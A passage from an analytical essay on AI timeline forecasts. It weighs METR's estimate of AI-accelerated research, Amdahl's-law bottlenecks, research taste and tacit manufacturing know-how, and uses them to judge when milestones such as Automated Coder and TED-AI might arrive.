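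The first two resemble Cotra's "parity" because they compare how AI would do without people to how people would do without AI. An AI company could reach both while its staff still had useful knowledge that its models lacked.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in spring 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. By August the group had a simple way to calculate the date. It starts from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers write software with AI, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028.

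The result depends heavily on the starting value. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04 as something like a lower bound, based on an earlier METR experiment. With that starting value, the milestone would take almost nine doublings to reach and would arrive about two years later.

In November the group forecast much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029.

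Their main reason was METR's assessment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

They then projected the date in several ways. Extrapolating research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helped them gave mid 2028. The full model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. Most of these projections rely on data from one company, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

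### Where the model leaves out know-how

The AI Futures Project's model represents capability as a single quantity, effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in software. A milestone arrives when effective compute is high enough. The model has no step in which an AI spends time learning how a particular firm or industry works.

This is a reasonable simplification for tasks like those in benchmarks, where models' scores on different tasks mostly rise together. But hardly any benchmark requires private know-how, so that pattern is weak evidence about jobs that do. A model with more effective compute might learn a fab's practices faster, but it would still need access to the fab to learn them.

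The forecasters partly adjust for this by hand. The model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. In August, Eli Lifland thought that modelling data properly would probably lengthen the forecast a little, particularly if AI-generated data turned out to be unreliable. Brendan Halstead worried that an idealized model might miss steps that have to happen one after another, so in a quarter of his simulations he required at least six months between Automated Coder and TED-AI. He also lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

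In the model, AI can eventually do every coding task, because the group finds it unrealistic that people would always be better at some important ones. The evidence on codification gives little reason to doubt this assumption. Software know-how leaves records, and an AI that lacks some of that know-how can run the program and see what breaks.

TED-AI would have to handle "virtually all cognitive tasks," including the work of a yield engineer at TSMC, and the leading models haven't been given data such as a year of TSMC's shift handovers. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar objection to the November forecast. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate AI research but expect it to need data from other fields before it becomes expert in them. METR studied only AI research, so its findings can't show whether AI could easily go from automating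 that research to expertise in other fields.

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by mid-2027, and an 80% chance that TED-AI would follow within six months. Ignoring later routes, the chance of TED-AI by the end of the year is 48%. If missing know-how halved the 80% to 40%, the chance of TED-AI would fall to 24%, but the forecast for AI research would not change.

### How much faster the AI companies are going

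METR's estimate of the acceleration has a wide margin. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studying internal data and staff surveys and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change.

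Tadepalli thinks companies might give their researchers more computing power for experiments, since they have good reason to do so as those researchers become more productive. In one published model, doubling the trend in experimental computing would make progress about 1.24 times as fast with no further help from AI.

Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported for themselves, which had reached 12 times by October in informal Slack polls. He calculated that even a sevenfold speed-up would make Anthropic willing to fire 98% of its researchers to keep its AI. The calculation values a researcher who works *k* times faster at roughly *k*² ordinary researchers, since people working side by side are a poor substitute for one person working faster. At a sevenfold speed-up, one in 49 researchers with AI could therefore roughly match the full staff without it.

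OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to have the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40%, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of about 1.3. The speed-up over having no AI must be larger, because the question compared two AI systems. Tadepalli put speed-ups of about 1.3 into a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt and found that overall progress would be only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast, but expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

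Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that AI assistance has a modest effect. Tadepalli points out that the company closed much of the public gap with its rivals, although its results on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to what METR found at Anthropic. That would be surprising if AI assistance already determined which company was ahead.

DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that self-improvement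 runs by itself.

Tadepalli and Kavukcuoglu can both be right. AI could be a major factor in a company's gains without doubling the pace of those gains, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

### The part that doesn't speed up

AI could write most of a company's code and still not speed up its research much, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the remainder takes as long as it used to, then

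speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If *s* = 100, AI does its share of the work 100 times faster. When that share is 90%, the work as a whole goes about 9 times faster. When it is 60%, the work as a whole goes only about 2.5 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI couldn't improve on 2.5, because the other 40% would take as long as before.

*p* is a share of research time, so the share of code that AI writes can't be used directly in the formula. Suppose coding fills half of a researcher's time, AI writes all the code, and steering and checking it takes half as long as writing it used to. Research then goes about 1.3 times faster. If steering and checking took only a tenth as long, research would go about 1.8 times faster. Two companies whose AI writes all their code could therefore see quite different speed-ups.

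In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. The formula would produce that gap if AI tripled the speed of 43–75% of the work. Respondents may also have used AI on tasks they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the effort.

The formula also implies that if AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times faster, it must have sped up at least 41% of whatever limits that progress. A speed-up of 1.1 times would require only 9%.

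The main objection is that the formula holds *p* fixed, while AI can do more of the work as it improves. Suppose AI starts with 60% of the work, and the remainder halves every year. With *s* = 100, the speed-up goes from 2.5 to 4.8 after one year, 9.2 after two and nearly 17 after three. The AI Futures Project's model accounts for this by letting the automated share of coding reach 100%.

People can also reorganize work so that the slow part matters less. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around it. An AI company might stop asking engineers to review every change and instead generate ten versions of each and test them automatically. If experiments are the slow part, better analysis may make some of them unnecessary.

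Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's estimate as proof that the strictest bottleneck views are wrong, since extra AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of computing power. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later, and considers this the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. His inference depends on METR being right about what caused the speedup. Cotra relies on the same estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), which projects superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

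The last few per cent of the work may also be unusually hard to automate. Companies first automate the tasks with the best records and quickest feedback, so the remaining work relies disproportionately on tacit knowledge. For Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher, the main question is how much of that work is research taste, and whether AI can acquire it.

### Judging which ideas are good

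Early tests of models' research judgement have given mixed results. The AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks whose results researchers could verify. Before Claude Mythos Preview was released, METR gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, which METR estimated would have taken an experienced research engineer several days to a week. Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. Mythos Preview was still poor at judging the quality of ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

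When an experiment quickly shows whether an idea worked, a company can use its own logs to train a model's research taste. Those logs will contain thousands of ideas and their results, including failures that no paper mentions. Proposals for AI safety research often lack a quick experimental result, and in those cases a model can learn only from experts' opinions.

Taste could therefore remain a bottleneck in some kinds of AI research much longer than in others. Researchers get quick feedback when they try to make a model score higher on a benchmark or train more cheaply, but not when they judge whether a safety method will still work on much stronger models. An AI company could come to prefer AI researchers to human ones overall while still relying on people for those judgments, which is a good reason to look at both a forecast's date and what its milestone leaves out.

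### When research needs a factory

AI could automate a good deal of hardware research in the same way as software research. Engineers design chips on computers, test the designs in simulation and send files to a fab. Improving the manufacturing process is different because someone has to run wafers. In the earlier example of a new fab, instant analysis made the work only 1.33 times faster, because the wafers still had to spend 18 months in the machines. To do better, an AI would have to learn more from each round of wafers, and a replication test would measure how well it could do that.

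The AI Futures Project's model leaves out the automation of hardware research, which its forecasters regard as a reason to expect faster progress than the model predicts. Halstead thought including it would make a gap of more than five years between Automated Coder and TED-AI quite unlikely, and he capped the gap at ten, five or two years in some of his simulations. Lifland shortened his forecast of this gap, mainly to allow for automated hardware research, automated hardware production and a more automated economy.

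The history of chipmaking suggests these adjustments are too large, at least where they depend on factories. TSMC had its own documents and experienced staff, but its first Arizona fab, announced in 2020, was only in trial production in 2024. CXMT allegedly had Samsung's recipe and some of Samsung's engineers, and still took about seven years to mass-produce advanced memory. AI could shorten these periods considerably. But if an extra factory takes even three years to build and bring into production, it can't help much with a two-year transition, and faster chip design would probably contribute far more.

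People who expect a much faster physical transformation often appeal to an "industrial explosion". Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson set out the argument in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for the research group Forethought. They argue that there are already plenty of people who can do manual work, so AI as good as the best engineers and managers could raise output by directing them, before capable robots exist in large numbers. These workers would help build robots and robot factories, which would then build more of themselves, and growth would no longer depend on the number of people. Later, machines working at a microscopic scale might reproduce even faster.

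Pooled experience answers part of the tacit knowledge objection. If workers with cameras carry out an AI's instructions, each mistake is recorded and every copy of the AI can learn from it. Irwin and Klenow found that a chip firm learns about three times as much per unit from its own output as from another firm's, which gives a rough idea of what pooling is worth. Each of ten equal firms would have effective experience of 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.7 times its own output, while a single AI running all ten would have 10 times. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of experience, the AI's costs would be about 27% lower. That would be a large advantage for a company, but it would not by itself amount to explosive progress.

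Intel provides better evidence for the argument. Once it copied everything, a new factory could match the original from the first test wafer. An industrial explosion would consist mostly of copies, so know-how might delay only the first robot factory and hardly affect the thousandth. If robot factories doubled in number every year once the first one worked, there would be 1,024 for each original one after ten years. If learning to run the first one took three of those years, there would be 128. Without that delay, but with each doubling taking two years, for instance because builders and suppliers couldn't keep up, there would be 32, so in this example slower doubling reduces the total more than a delayed start does.

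Copying also works only while the design stays the same. Experience with one generation of memory chips helped little with the next, and Intel warned against using its copying method to develop new processes. Robot makers who kept improving their robots would have to keep relearning how to build them, though they could stop changing a good design and make many copies of it.

The first stage has the weakest support. In the biology trial of 2025, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those without it, though today's models might help more. But nobody has yet shown an AI running a complicated production line by directing people who don't know the trade. The argument also depends on workers, managers and governments cooperating, and on mines, power and suppliers expanding at a similar pace.

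### Which forecasts should move

The evidence on codification gives little reason to change forecasts of Automated Coder. An AI working inside the company that developed it has records, quick feedback and colleagues to ask, and these are the conditions under which software has learned unwritten skills. People who expect that coding won't be automated for years need another argument, such as a shortage of computing power or models' poor reliability.

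The case of the Superhuman AI Researcher is less clear. Research taste is a gap, but companies can probably close much of it by training on their own results. I would therefore worry less about unwritten knowledge than about the wide range of METR's estimate and the contrast between Anthropic and DeepMind. Both are reasons to spread a forecast out beyond 2027, even if all the relevant knowledge were written down.

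Forecasts should put TED-AI later, and how much later depends on what its definition requires. If it requires an AI that could learn a yield engineer's job as fast as a gifted new employee, TED-AI might arrive soon after AI research is automated. If it requires an AI that could already do the job better than TSMC's best engineers, that AI would need TSMC's records or time in a fab, and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 looks too high.

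Forecasts that depend on new factories, including those of an industrial explosion and of self-sufficient AI, should also move later. The cases in which newcomers had experienced help suggest adding a few years, perhaps less if the original firm cooperates and lets the AI measure everything, but not decades. The Soviet chip industry lagged for decades, but it also lacked good materials, strong incentives and free access to Western machines. Lee's median of 50 years for self-sufficient AI depends mainly on robots, so this evidence hardly affects it. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, so a delay of three or four years in the fabs would matter much more to her forecast than to his.
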